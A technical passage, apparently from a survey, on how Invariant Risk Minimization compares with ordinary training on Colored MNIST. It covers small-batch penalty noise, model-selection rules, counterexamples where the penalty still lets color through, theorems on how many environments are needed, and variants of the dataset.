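| About 71% | About 66% | IRM works about as well as in published runs | Nothing |
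| Well below 75% | Well above 75% | The network uses color in reverse | Test on gray digits |

The same settings can produce different rows of this table if the starting weights differ. After trying many settings, the programmer reached more than 70% accuracy in training and more than 60% in the test, but found training quite unstable across random seeds. The original IRM results had a standard deviation of 2.5 points over ten runs, and Ramé and colleagues got 1.8 with the same settings. For ERM, the standard deviations were 0.6 and 0.7 points.

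When scores vary this much, reporting only the best run is misleading. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 standard deviations, which is nearly four points for the original IRM experiment and one point for ERM. A comparison should therefore report the mean over all seeds, including runs that collapsed.

### Noisy penalties in small batches

With 25,000 images in a batch, the code can square the gradient directly, but in small batches this overestimates the penalty on average. For the digit-only predictor $0.5 \cdot X_1$, each image contributes −0.25 to the gradient if its label matches the digit and +0.75 if it does not. Three quarters of the labels match, so the true average is zero. The average over a batch of $b$ images is rarely exactly zero, and the expected value of its square is $0.1875/b$.

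At $b = 64$ this is 0.0029, which multiplied by 91,257 gives the digit-only predictor a penalty of about 267. A constant output of zero has no penalty. Squaring noisy gradients therefore pushes the network toward collapse even after a good warm-up.

The two-batch estimate removes this bias. The example code by Arjovsky and colleagues shuffles the data, computes one gradient from the images in even positions and another from the images in odd positions, and multiplies the two. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average. The product is sometimes negative, so a negative penalty in a training log is not necessarily a bug.

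The estimate is now right on average but still noisy. The table shows both problems for the digit-only predictor, whose true penalty is zero. For comparison, the true penalty of the color-only predictor $0.7 \cdot X_2$ is 0.0049.

| Images per environment in a batch | Average of the squared gradient | Standard deviation of the two-half product |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.023 | 0.047 |
| 64 | 0.0029 | 0.0059 |
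| 512 | 0.0004 | 0.0007 |
| 25,000 | 0.000008 | 0.000015 |

With 64 images, the noise is larger than the signal meant to separate color from digit. Training averages over many steps, so the signal is not lost, but a large $\lambda$ amplifies the noise at each step.

DomainBed draws the batch size at random from 8 to 512 images per environment, and half of the draws are below 64. Ramé and colleagues measured how relying on a single batch at a time affects two rival penalties. Fishr compares the variance of gradients between environments, and V-REx compares average losses. With the reversed environment held out and settings chosen by test accuracy, Fishr scored 34.0% when it used each batch alone and 58.9% when it used a running average over past batches. The same change raised V-REx from 55.2% to 59.9%.

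In the original setup with 25,000 images per batch, the same form of Fishr reached 69.5% without a running average. The researchers suspect that small batches hide slight differences in correlation between environments. The two setups also used different networks and image sizes, so batch size may not explain the whole gap. The researchers did not try the running average on IRM, whose penalty has the same weakness.

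### How the original settings were chosen

*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* follows the tuning procedure of the original IRM paper, which it describes as picking the model with the best worst-case performance over the training and test environments. If performance is measured by accuracy, each network's score is the lower of its training and test accuracies, which is 17.1% for the original ERM network and 66.9% for the IRM network.

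Choosing a model by the lower of its training and test accuracies, rather than by test accuracy alone, rules out a network that uses color in reverse, because such a network does badly in training. But the rule still uses test labels, which would not exist in a real application, to set $\lambda$, the length of the warm-up and every other hyperparameter.

The independent programmer went further and stopped each run once accuracy looked acceptable in all environments, including the test environment. The programmer admitted that this was bad practice but could not find a principled way to decide when to stop using only the training environments.

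### Three selection rules in DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They compared three rules:

- **Training-environment validation.** Set aside a fifth of each training environment, pool these images, and choose the network with the highest accuracy on them.
- **Leave-one-environment-out.** For each candidate setting, train with one training environment missing and score the network on the missing one. Repeat for each training environment, choose the setting with the best average, and retrain on all of them.
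- **Test-environment validation.** Choose the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the test environment. Each method gets only 20 looks at these images, one per setting, and only the final network of each run counts.

For every method and test environment, they drew 20 random settings, and they repeated the procedure three times with fresh draws. For IRM, $\lambda$ ranged from 0.1 to 100,000 on a logarithmic scale. About a third of the draws were above 1,000, so a typical search contained six or seven networks with a strong penalty. The table gives test accuracies in percent, with columns labeled by the flip rate of the held-out environment.

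| Selection rule | Method | 0.1 held out | 0.2 held out | 0.9 held out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | ERM | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| | IRM | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 |
| Leave one out | ERM | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 34.2 |
| | IRM | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 | 36.3 |
| Test environment | ERM | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 58.5 |
| | IRM | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 70.2 |

IRM's 11.7-point lead in average accuracy under the test-environment rule comes entirely from the reversed-environment column, where it leads by 35 points. In that column, choosing settings by test accuracy raises ERM's score from 10.0% to 30.0%. Comparing an IRM network chosen on test data with an ERM network chosen on training data would therefore widen IRM's lead by 20 points for reasons unrelated to its penalty.

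These scores date from 2020. The gap is smaller in the 2021 version of the benchmark, from which Ramé and colleagues took most of their baseline scores. With the reversed environment held out, IRM scored 58.5% and ERM 28.7% under test-environment selection, compared with 10.2% and 10.0% under training-environment selection.

DomainBed's IRM figure of 58.5% has a standard error of 3.3 points over three repetitions, which corresponds to a standard deviation of nearly 6 points. The original paper reports standard deviations, so its ±2.5 is not directly comparable with DomainBed's ±3.3.

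Repeated numbers can also be mistaken for independent confirmation. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) lists the same averages as the table by Ramé and colleagues, 67.7% for IRM and 57.8% for ERM, with identical error bars. A tally of how often IRM has beaten ERM on this benchmark should include this result only once.

### Why validation on the training environments favors color

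With the reversed environment held out, a classifier that uses only color is right on 85% of the pooled validation images, and one that uses only the digit is right on 75%. DomainBed's validation set has about 9,300 images, so the standard error of an accuracy is about 0.4 points, and chance will almost never close the ten-point gap. Selecting the network with the highest validation accuracy from 20 trained networks therefore picks one that follows color. This method chooses an IRM network only if its $\lambda$ was too small to matter or its penalty started too late, so it becomes less likely to choose an IRM network as IRM works better.

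More validation data would only make it more certain that the selected model relies on color. Choosing by validation loss has the same problem, because using color also lowers the loss. Choosing by the full IRMv1 objective, a strategy from earlier work that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention, cannot set $\lambda$ either. The penalty is never negative, so the smallest $\lambda$ always gives the lowest achievable objective.

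Leaving out one training environment for validation tests the network on conditions it has not seen. But Colored MNIST has only two training environments, so each trial network trains on just one, and IRM has no second environment to compare it with. When the test environment is the reversed one, a color rule learned at a flip rate of 0.1 scores 80% at 0.2, and one learned at 0.2 scores 90% at 0.1. The average is again 85%, so this method still favors a network that relies on color over one that relies on digit shape.

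When the held-out test environment has a flip rate of 0.1, the rates left for training are 0.2 and 0.9. A color rule learned at 0.2 scores 10% at 0.9, and one learned at 0.9 scores 20% at 0.2. A network that has learned nothing scores 50%, which is higher than both. This probably explains why the leave-one-out scores in the first two columns are close to 50%, even though ordinary training reaches over 70% there.

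### Choosing settings without the test environment

Researchers disagree about which model-selection rule is legitimate. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept selecting a model by its performance on the test environment as valid benchmarking. They ask researchers who do this to label their results clearly and limit access to the test data, because without a limit they could train on the test environment.

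Ramé and colleagues defend it by arguing that real users would label at least a few samples from the new conditions before relying on a model. They also point out that networks with equal accuracy on held-out training data can behave very differently elsewhere, and that validation on training data favors weak penalties.

On Colored MNIST, test-environment selection shows that IRMv1 can find a network that mostly ignores color, but ordinary validation on the training environments can't identify that network. A fair report would give scores under both selection rules, apply the same rules to ERM, and allow both methods the same number of trials.

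Choosing the model on a separate validation environment avoids using the test data. The independent programmer suggests this for real datasets, which would then need at least four environments: two for training, one for validation and one for testing. In Colored MNIST, the validation environment does not have to reverse the colors, because the digit predicts the label better than the color does at any flip rate above 0.25. At a rate of 0.5, the gap in accuracy is 25 percentage points, and a few hundred images would be enough to detect it.

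ERM can also train on the validation images. If they join the training data as a third environment with equal weight, the mean flip rate becomes $(0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5)/3 = 0.267$. This is just above the label noise of 0.25, so the ideal ERM predictor now follows the digit, though by only 0.04 in its output. A trained network would probably still use color on digits it classifies poorly. Even so, anyone who gives IRM a validation environment should also report ERM trained on all three environments.

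An experimenter can also use the training environments to check a network. Ramé and colleagues suggest considering *calibration*, or how well a network's confidence matches how often it is right, in future benchmarks. The IRMv1 gradient measures one aspect of calibration in each environment and can be computed on held-out training images. One could then discard every network whose gradients differ clearly from zero and choose the most accurate of the rest.

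In the two-bit model, this check would reject the color-only predictor $0.7 \cdot X_2$, because its gradients are −0.07 and +0.07 and the standard errors on DomainBed's validation sets would be below 0.01. The digit-only predictor would pass, and its 75% accuracy would beat the 50% of a constant output. However, the check can be no better than the penalty, and some predictors that use color have zero gradient in both training environments.

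## Predictors that satisfy the IRM penalty and still use color

A predictor can use color and still have an IRMv1 gradient of zero in every training environment. If it also has a lower training loss than the digit-only predictor, raising the penalty weight pushes training toward the predictor that uses color. Kamath and colleagues found a case in the two-bit model where the resulting predictor does worse than ERM when the colors are reversed.

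The failure arises because the practical form of IRM restricts the classifier $w$. Exact IRM lets $w$ be any function of the features, while the scalar version, which IRMv1 approaches as $\lambda$ grows, tests only whether rescaling the outputs would lower the risk.

### A case where IRM does worse than ERM

The counterexample has label noise of 0.1, color flip rates of 0.2 and 0.25 in training, and a color flip rate of 0.9 at test. The digit matches the label 90% of the time, while color matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. Color is therefore the weaker cue in training, unlike in the original benchmark.

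The table gives each method's solution for a high digit, with squared loss and unlimited data. For low digits the outputs have the opposite sign.

| Method | Output, digit and color agree | Output, they disagree | Loss, $p_e = 0.2$ | Loss, $p_e = 0.25$ | Loss in test, $p_e = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.304 |
| Exact IRM | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
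| Scalar version of IRM | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.382 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Kamath and colleagues report a test loss of 0.28 for ERM. Their ERM predictor has that loss at a flip rate of 0.8, but at 0.9 its loss is 0.30, which doesn't change the ranking.

The ERM predictor is $0.69 \cdot X_1 + 0.25 \cdot X_2$, where $X_1$ is the digit class and $X_2$ is the color. The scalar version of IRM gives $0.63 \cdot X_1 + 0.33 \cdot X_2$, which puts about a third more weight on color. Kamath and colleagues computed the IRMv1 solution at many values of $\lambda$ and found that it moved smoothly from the ERM predictor to the scalar IRM predictor, relying more on color as $\lambda$ grew.

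The first three predictors in the table follow the digit when the two cues disagree, so they have 90% accuracy at every flip rate. In the two-bit model, the failure shows up only in the loss, because the predictors are confident on the wrong images. A network that misreads some digits can also lose accuracy.

### Finding the predictors with zero gradient

Let $u$ be the output for a high digit when digit and color agree, and $v$ the output when they disagree. A predictor is called *odd* if its outputs for low digits in the same two cases are $-u$ and $-v$. Kamath and colleagues focus on odd predictors because the data and the loss have the same symmetry, and so do the solutions in the table.

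For squared loss, the IRMv1 gradient is the average of $f^2 - fY$, where $f$ is the output and $Y$ the label. With label noise of 0.1 and flip rate $p$, digit and color agree on a share $0.9 - 0.8p$ of the images. Adding up the four combinations of matching and mismatching cues gives

$$(0.9 - 0.8p)\,u^2 + (0.1 + 0.8p)\,v^2 - (0.9 - p)\,u - (p - 0.1)\,v$$

As shown earlier, a gradient that is zero at two flip rates is zero at all of them, so the constant part and the coefficient of $p$ must both be zero:

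$$0.9u^2 + 0.1v^2 - 0.9u + 0.1v = 0$$

$$(u - v)\big(1 - 0.8(u + v)\big) = 0$$

The second equation leaves two possibilities. If $u = v$, the predictor ignores color, and the first equation becomes $u^2 - 0.8u = 0$. Its solutions are $u = 0$, which always predicts zero, and $u = 0.8$, which is the digit-only predictor.

Otherwise $u + v = 1.25$. Substituting $v = 1.25 - u$ into the first equation gives

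$$u^2 - 1.25u + 0.28125 = 0, \qquad u = \frac{1.25 \pm \sqrt{0.4375}}{2}$$

so $u$ is 0.9557 or 0.2943, and $v$ is the other number. Both predictors use color. The one with $u = 0.9557$ becomes more confident when color agrees with the digit, and its mirror image becomes less confident.

For the first solution at $p = 0.2$, the average of $f^2$ is $0.74 \times 0.9557^2 + 0.26 \times 0.2943^2 = 0.698$, and the average of $fY$ is $0.70 \times 0.9557 + 0.10 \times 0.2943 = 0.698$. At $p = 0.25$, both averages are 0.665. The two averages are equal in each environment, so the gradient is zero in both.

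The zero-gradient condition for each environment defines an ellipse in the plane of $u$ and $v$, and the ellipses for different flip rates all cross at the same four points. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, Huh and Baidya (2022) analyzed a linear regression with one stable and one spurious feature and also found two ellipses that met at four points. One of the two non-invariant solutions had a lower training loss than the invariant one.

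### Errors that cancel

Exact IRM would reject the color-using predictor because its outputs do not equal the average label in either training environment. The next table shows the average label among high digits and how much each group of images contributes to the gradient.

| Flip rate | Average label, cues agree (output 0.956) | Average label, cues disagree (output 0.294) | Gradient from agreeing images | Gradient from disagreeing images |
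|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.946 | 0.385 | +0.007 | −0.007 |
| 0.25 | 0.929 | 0.500 | +0.018 | −0.018 |
| 0.9 | 0.000 | 0.976 | +0.164 | −0.164 |

The output is too high when the cues agree and too low when they disagree. Shrinking all outputs would lower the loss in the first case and raise it by the same amount in the second, so no small rescaling lowers the total loss. The same is true on reversed colors, where both errors are very large.

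Huh and Baidya attribute the failure to a difference in what the two conditions keep constant across environments. With squared loss, exact IRM requires that examples with an output of 0.3, for instance, have an average label of 0.3 in every environment. The scalar condition requires only that, within each environment, the average of output times label equal the average squared output. Both averages can change between environments, so a predictor can satisfy the condition in all of them without being invariant.

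Kamath and colleagues proved that a linear classifier of any dimension allows the same predictors as a single scalar, so using a linear classifier on many features doesn't rule out the predictors that use color. Only a nonlinear classifier can adjust the output at 0.956 separately from the output at 0.294.

Arjovsky and colleagues warned in 2019 that requiring only a linear classifier to be optimal could give a non-invariant predictor zero penalty. Their example was a representation that outputs zero for every input. If the average label is not zero, that predictor is not invariant, yet no linear rescaling can improve it. They expected the ordinary loss term to rule out such cases, because minimizing it should push the representation toward one for which the fixed classifier is optimal. But they left open whether the two terms together would rule out every non-invariant predictor.

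In the two-bit counterexample, the loss term favors the color-using predictor over the digit-only one, because the two have equal penalties and the color-using predictor has lower training loss.

One can test a trained IRM model for these canceling errors by grouping held-out images from the training environments by the model's output and comparing each group's average label between environments. In the counterexample, the averages for disagreeing images are 0.385 and 0.500. With 25,000 images per environment, this difference is more than seven standard errors, even though both IRMv1 gradients are zero.

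### More environments do not help

Adding training environments can't remove the two color-using solutions, because their gradients are zero at every flip rate. It can only change which of the four solutions has the lowest loss.

When the gradient is zero, the loss equals $\tfrac12(1 - \mathbb{E}[fY])$. For the predictor with $u = 0.9557$, this is about $0.085 + 0.331p$, compared with 0.18 for the digit-only predictor at any flip rate. The two losses are equal at $p = 0.288$. Because the loss is linear in $p$, its average over equally weighted environments depends only on their mean flip rate.

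With training rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, for example, the mean is 0.25 and the scalar version still selects the color-using predictor. Adding a fifth environment with a rate of 0.5 raises the mean to 0.30, and the scalar version switches to the digit-only predictor. Above a mean of about 0.71, it selects the mirror-image predictor.

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) treats the training loss and the penalty as separate goals. In its version of the failure case, with flip rates of 0.11 and 0.4, the color-using predictor has the same penalty as the digit-only predictor and a lower loss, so no weighting of the two goals can make the digit-only predictor the best choice.

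IRM does at least as well as ERM at some mean flip rates below 0.288. The next table keeps the label noise at 0.1 and varies the mean flip rate in training. The last three columns give the loss on reversed colors.

| Mean flip rate in training | ERM output when cues disagree | ERM | Scalar version of IRM | Digit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.36, follows color | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 0.169 | 0.29, follows digit | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
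| 0.225 | 0.45, follows digit | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 0.35 | 0.66, follows digit | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

At a mean of 0.05, color is the stronger cue and ERM fails badly. The scalar version of IRM still uses some color, but its test loss is less than half of ERM's. At a mean of about 0.169, the ERM solution is one of the four zero-gradient predictors, so IRMv1 gives the same solution as ERM at every value of $\lambda$. ERM does better only when the mean is between about 0.17 and 0.29, a range that includes the counterexample and in which ERM already follows the digit.

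The result is therefore a weaker objection to IRM in the setting it was designed for, where a strong spurious cue misleads ERM. But it shows that a zero penalty is not evidence that a model ignores color.

### Why the original benchmark escapes

The calculation works for any level of label noise $\alpha$. Let $A = 1 - 2\alpha$ be the digit's correlation with the label. The closed form below is due to Léon Bottou, one of the authors of the original IRM paper, and Kamath and colleagues include it with his permission. The two color-using solutions are

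$$\frac{1}{2A}\,X_1 \;\pm\; \sqrt{\frac12 - \frac{1}{4A^2}}\;X_2$$

The number under the square root is positive only if $A^2 > \tfrac12$, which requires label noise below 0.146 or above 0.854. With the original benchmark's noise of 0.25, the number is $-\tfrac12$, so the color-using solutions do not exist.

Comparing the losses as before shows that, for label noise below 0.146, the scalar version favors color when the mean flip rate $\bar p$ satisfies $1 - 2\bar p > A\sqrt{2A^2 - 1}$.

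| Label noise | Color weight in the color-using solution | The scalar version selects it when the mean flip rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | never |
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.146 |
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.288 |
| 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.431 |
| 0.25 | no such solution | never |

The problem therefore occurs only when label noise is low but nonzero. A builder could easily run into it by accident by reducing the label noise from 0.25 to 0.10 to make the benchmark more realistic. Just below the threshold, the range of flip rates is wide, but the color weight is small.

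These thresholds are for squared loss, but the original experiment used cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, Kamath and colleagues found the same failure at label noise below 0.077. Their example has label noise of 0.05 and flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The digit-only predictor assigns 95% confidence to every prediction, while the color-using solution assigns 99.3% when the cues agree and 71.2% when they disagree. On reversed colors, the color-using solution has a cross-entropy of 0.52, compared with 0.44 for ERM and 0.20 for the digit-only predictor.

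### Tests with neural networks

Kamath and colleagues tested whether the failure carries over to images by training the fully connected network from the original IRM experiment on colored digits with squared loss. They ran each method 100 times with randomly drawn settings and training splits, then compared the full distributions of test losses so they did not have to use the test environment to choose settings.

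The settings came from the ranges used in 2019. Hidden layers had 64 to 511 units. For IRMv1, $\lambda$ stayed at 1 during a warm-up of 50 to 250 steps, then jumped to a value between 100 and 1,000,000.

On the original benchmark, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, though slightly higher than that of the best invariant predictor. On the counterexample, the two methods performed about the same. For both, the network with the lowest training objective had a test loss of about 0.5, no better than always predicting zero.

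IRMv1 therefore lost its advantage over ERM. The two-bit calculation predicts that it would do worse than ERM, but it did not. One likely reason is that the penalty is very small at the ERM solution, where the two gradients are only +0.0013 and −0.0013, less than the sampling error of about 0.002 with 25,000 images. In the two-bit model, the scalar solution ranks above the ERM solution only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 1,900.

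The network also has to extract digit and color from the same pixels, while the two-bit model receives them separately. Kamath and colleagues therefore built a network with two branches, one for the gray image and one for the color. Each branch outputs one number, and a layer of eight units combines the two numbers. The disadvantage of IRMv1 became more apparent with this design.

The failure was clearest when the cues' roles were reversed, with color as the stable feature and digit shape as the spurious one. With cross-entropy, the failure was generally harder to see, but still more visible in this reversed setup. The two-bit model treats the original and reversed tasks as identical, but a network identifies color perfectly and digits only approximately. The experiments support the theory best where the network most resembles the two-bit model.

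Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on a colored-digit version of the failure case, and their results look better for IRM. Over ten runs, IRMv1 scored 76.8% on the test environment and ERM 73.3%, against a theoretical best of 90%. IRMv1's accuracy varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The counterexample concerns loss, so these results do not contradict it. Both methods would score 90% in the two-bit model, so the accuracy gap must come from how the networks handle digits they cannot read reliably, or from memorized training labels.

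### Exact IRM can also choose badly

Enforcing exact IRM would remove the two color-using predictors, but Kamath and colleagues show that exact IRM can still pick a poor predictor when several are invariant. In their example, two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label is $0.3 \cdot X_1$ given $X_1$ alone and $0.3 \cdot X_2$ given $X_2$ alone, so each input alone gives an invariant predictor.

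The environments differ in how often $X_2$ is zero, and a zero carries no information about the label. If $X_2$ is rarely zero in training, the predictor based on $X_2$ has a lower loss than the one based on $X_1$, and IRM selects it. If $X_2$ is almost always zero in another environment, the selected predictor is barely better than a constant there. The predictor based on $X_1$ has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. Colored MNIST avoids this problem because the digit gives the only useful invariant predictor.

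### How many environments linear IRM needs

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* examines a different failure, in which there are too few environments for the number of spurious features. In its model, the label is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment. The label shifts the averages of two sets of features, both with Gaussian noise. The averages and noise levels of the stable features are the same in every environment, whereas those of the $d_e$ spurious features vary. The learner receives some transformation of all the features and has unlimited data.

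Suppose the transformation and the representation are both linear, and let $E$ be the number of training environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved that the outcome depends on whether $E$ is larger than $d_e$:

- If $E > d_e$, then apart from degenerate cases, every useful predictor that meets the IRM constraint ignores the spurious features. The best invariant predictor is then the IRM solution.
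- If $E \le d_e$ and the spurious averages in the training environments are linearly independent, some predictor that uses spurious features also meets the constraint. Its loss and its error rate are both lower than those of the best invariant predictor, so IRM prefers it.

The second case can arise with two spurious features, each with noise variance 1. In the first environment, their averages for label +1 are 2 and 1, and in the second they are 1 and 2. For label −1 the signs are reversed. Each feature alone varies in strength between the environments, but their sum has an average of 3 for label +1 and a variance of 2 in both. The best weight on the sum is therefore the same in both environments, and the IRM penalty does not rule it out. In a third environment where both averages are 1, the sum would average 2 and the best weight would be different.

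In general, each environment rules out one direction in the space of spurious features, so $d_e$ environments still leave a combination that looks stable, and more than $d_e$ are needed. This threshold is lower than the one in the linear general position theorem, and it comes with a proof that fewer environments are not enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that when $E \le d_e$, a predictor that uses only spurious features can meet the constraint. This predictor has a lower error rate than the best invariant predictor in any environment where the stable-looking combination is a strong enough cue.

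Colored digits have one spurious feature and two training environments, which is enough environments by this count. The counterexample also has enough, but the scalar version still uses color. The theorem assumes Gaussian features, so it does not cover the counterexample, where digit class and color each take two values. Huh and Baidya also note that the guarantee for IRMv1 relies on binary labels and additive Gaussian noise, and that the method can fail in linear problems with other kinds of noise.

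### A near-zero penalty far from the training data

For nonlinear representations, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* constructs a predictor that looks invariant in training and behaves like ERM elsewhere. Its representation outputs only the stable features when the spurious features fall inside a ball around one of their training clusters, and outputs both the stable and the spurious features otherwise. The classifier on top is the one that ERM would choose.

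Suppose there are 100 spurious features with noise variance 1. A training example then typically lies about 10 units from the center of its cluster. Under the theorem's bound, fewer than four training examples in a million fall outside balls of radius 14, so a dataset of 50,000 images would probably contain none. The penalty shrinks with the square of the fraction of examples outside the balls, so it is practically zero.

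If the test environment's center lies at least 44 units from every training center, the predictor matches the ERM solution on more than 99.99% of test examples. If the spurious features also reverse strongly enough, and the ERM classifier worked reasonably well in each training environment, the predictor's error rate exceeds 97%. IRM is meant for such distant environments, and ERM already does reasonably well on nearby ones.

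The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. A network would have to learn to switch its behavior in a region where it has seen almost no data, and the IRM objective neither rewards nor penalizes this if the training set has no examples from that region. Any method that evaluates a flexible model only on its training data also leaves the model's behavior elsewhere unconstrained. The proof is a good reason not to treat a low penalty as a guarantee, but it is weaker evidence about what an IRM network does in practice.

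Colored digits meet some of the assumptions behind the two theorems:

| Assumption | Colored digits |
|---|---|
| Labels have the same probabilities in every environment | Yes |
| Stable features keep the same relation to the label | Yes, the digit does |
| Stable and spurious features are independent given the label | Yes |
| Features have Gaussian noise | No, digit class and color each take two values |
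| Inputs are a linear function of the features (linear theorem) | Yes in the two-bit model, no for images |
| More environments than spurious features (needed for success) | Yes, two against one |
| Many spurious features and a distant test environment (nonlinear theorem) | No |

Given the last row, the nonlinear theorem does not explain poor results on Colored MNIST. With one spurious feature, its bound allows up to 88% of training examples to fall outside the balls, so the penalty need not be small. The test images also have the same two colors as the training images, so there is no unfamiliar region where the network could switch to color.

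### Later replies

Chen and colleagues responded to the two-bit counterexample by adding a second penalty on differences in loss between environments. They proved that the two penalties together recover the exact invariant predictors in the two-bit model at any label noise strictly between 0 and 1. In the counterexample, the color-using predictor violates the added condition because its losses in the two environments are 0.151 and 0.167. The digit-only predictor satisfies it because its loss is the same in both.

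Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the original IRM paper, has since conceded much of the criticism. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), he writes that the evidence for IRM as a better alternative to ERM "was limited", citing both Kamath and Rosenfeld. One reason he gives is that a single label provides only a few bits of information about which mechanism produced it. The other is that the full IRM problem is so hard to solve that people use approximations such as IRMv1. He still defends invariance as a goal, but now proposes looking for it in the longer answers of language models.

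Researchers still usually use the scalar form. Grunenwald and colleagues, whose text-classification tests favored IRM, describe IRMv1 with its fixed scalar classifier as the standard way to apply the method.

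## Cases where ERM already suffices or the data are too few

IRM can improve on ERM only if the two methods would learn different predictors from unlimited data. On some colored-digit datasets they would learn the same one, even though relying on color works in training but fails in the test. On others they would learn different predictors, but the training set is too small for the IRM penalty to distinguish the two.

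### Four ways to link color and label

In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja and colleagues compared the two methods on the original Colored MNIST and on three variants, which differ in how color comes to correlate with the label. Let $Y_0$ be the label derived from the digit (1 for high digits). Let $N$ be a label flip that equals 1 with probability 0.25, and let $N^e$ be a second flip that equals 1 with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other, and 0.9 in the test environment. The sign $\oplus$ means that a second bit of 1 flips the first bit. The color $C$ is green for 1 and red for 0.

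| Source of the link | Final label | Color |
|---|---|---|
| Label (the original recipe) | $Y = Y_0 \oplus N$ | $C = Y \oplus N^e$ |
| Confounder | $Y = Y_0 \oplus N$ | $C = N \oplus N^e$ |
| Mixture | $Y = Y_0 \oplus N$ | $Y \oplus N^e$ with probability 0.8, otherwise $N \oplus N^e$ |
| Selection | $Y = Y_0$ | Random, but an image stays in the data with probability $1 - \psi^e$ if $C = Y$ and $\psi^e$ if not |

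The selection rates $\psi^e$ are again 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, so color matches the label on 90%, 80% and 10% of the images that remain. This dataset has no label noise.

A *confounder* is a hidden variable that affects both the label and another feature. Here it is the label flip $N$, and color is a noisy record of whether the flip happened. A flipped low digit has label 1 and a flipped high digit has label 0, so green goes with label 1 among low digits and label 0 among high digits. These two links cancel, so color alone carries almost no information about the label, but color and digit together carry a lot. The rule "keep the digit's label if the image is red, reverse it if green" outputs $Y_0 \oplus C$, which equals $Y \oplus N^e$, so it is right 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in the three environments. For a network that reads every digit perfectly, the confounded dataset therefore reduces to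 the two-bit model, with $Y_0 \oplus C$ in place of color.

In the mixture, both equations color low digits by the original recipe, but they tend to give high digits opposite colors. Color matches the label on only 74% and 68% of training images, so it predicts the label slightly less well than the digit, which matches on 75%.

### Results from 1,000 to 60,000 images

The table gives the error on the test environment in percent, averaged over ten trials. The first number in each cell is for ERM and the second for IRM.

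| Training images | Selection | Confounder | Label | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.3 / 42.8 | 65.2 / 65.6 | 78.0 / 77.1 | 65.4 / 67.0 |
| 5,000 | 23.9 / 28.9 | 67.9 / 67.6 | 75.2 / 74.9 | 62.9 / 61.1 |
| 10,000 | 15.8 / 14.8 | 66.9 / 59.3 | 74.7 / 60.4 | 62.1 / 51.5 |
| 30,000 | 9.9 / 11.2 | 67.3 / 47.0 | 69.9 / 49.6 | 60.5 / 35.0 |
| 60,000 | 8.2 / 9.6 | 67.6 / 44.9 | 72.0 / 32.8 | 59.7 / 32.8 |

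In the dataset built with selection, whether ERM or IRM has the lower error varies with sample size, and both errors fall below 10%. In the other three datasets, more data barely helps ERM. IRM needs about 10,000 images to outperform it, and at 60,000 its error is still noticeably above the 25% of a digit-only rule.

With a confounder, IRM's error of 45% is far below ERM's 68% but only slightly better than guessing. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that confounded correlations are harder to remove and may need more samples. The confounded problem is statistically equivalent to the two-bit model, so the extra difficulty probably lies in how a network learns to combine digit and color. ERM has a lower error on the mixture because an ideal ERM predictor would follow color only on low digits, for an error of about 58%, compared with 90% on the confounded and original datasets.

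Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty weight $\lambda$ by accuracy on held-out training data. This rule normally favors networks that rely on color, but their smallest candidate was 10,000, so it could not lead them to a network close to ERM. They also trained IRM for 1,000 steps of 512 images at every dataset size, which is about ten passes over the largest training set and more than 500 over the smallest. The table's poor results on small sets may therefore come partly from memorization as well as from a shortage of information.

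### Stable labels given the whole image

Selection produces a strong correlation between color and label but leaves nothing for IRM to remove. In the original dataset, the chance that a high digit in red, the color that does not match label 1, has label 1 is 25% in the first training environment, 43% in the second and 96% in the test environment. In the selection dataset it is 100% in all three, because the digit determines the label and discarding images cannot change that. The best predictor on the full image is therefore the same in every environment, and ERM finds it given enough data. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*, where the mix of inputs changes between environments but the label given the input does not.

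The absence of label noise is essential here. Suppose the digit determined the label only 99% of the time and selection acted on the final label. The chance of label 1 for a red high digit would then vary slightly across the three environments, at 92%, 96% and 99.9%. At 75%, the chances would be 25%, 43% and 96%, and the data would have exactly the same distribution as the original Colored MNIST. The choice between IRM and ERM therefore doesn't depend on whether color came from selection or from the label.

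Choe and colleagues tried a noise-free version of Colored MNIST that has the same distribution as the selection dataset. Their test errors of 7.3% for ERM and 9.0% for IRMv1 are close to the 8.2% and 9.6% here.

Ahuja and colleagues use the distinction to explain why ERM performs so well in the DomainBed comparison. Most of its datasets are photographs and drawings that people labeled by looking at them, so the label given the image should be nearly the same in every environment. A second possible reason they give is that photographs and sketches of the same bird may have features that hardly overlap. They also suggest training ERM models separately on two overlapping environments and comparing their predictions. If the predictions differ a lot, the models are probably relying on spurious features and IRM may help. This check takes little compute, though with small samples the predictions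 can also differ by chance.

### What the sample-size bounds guarantee

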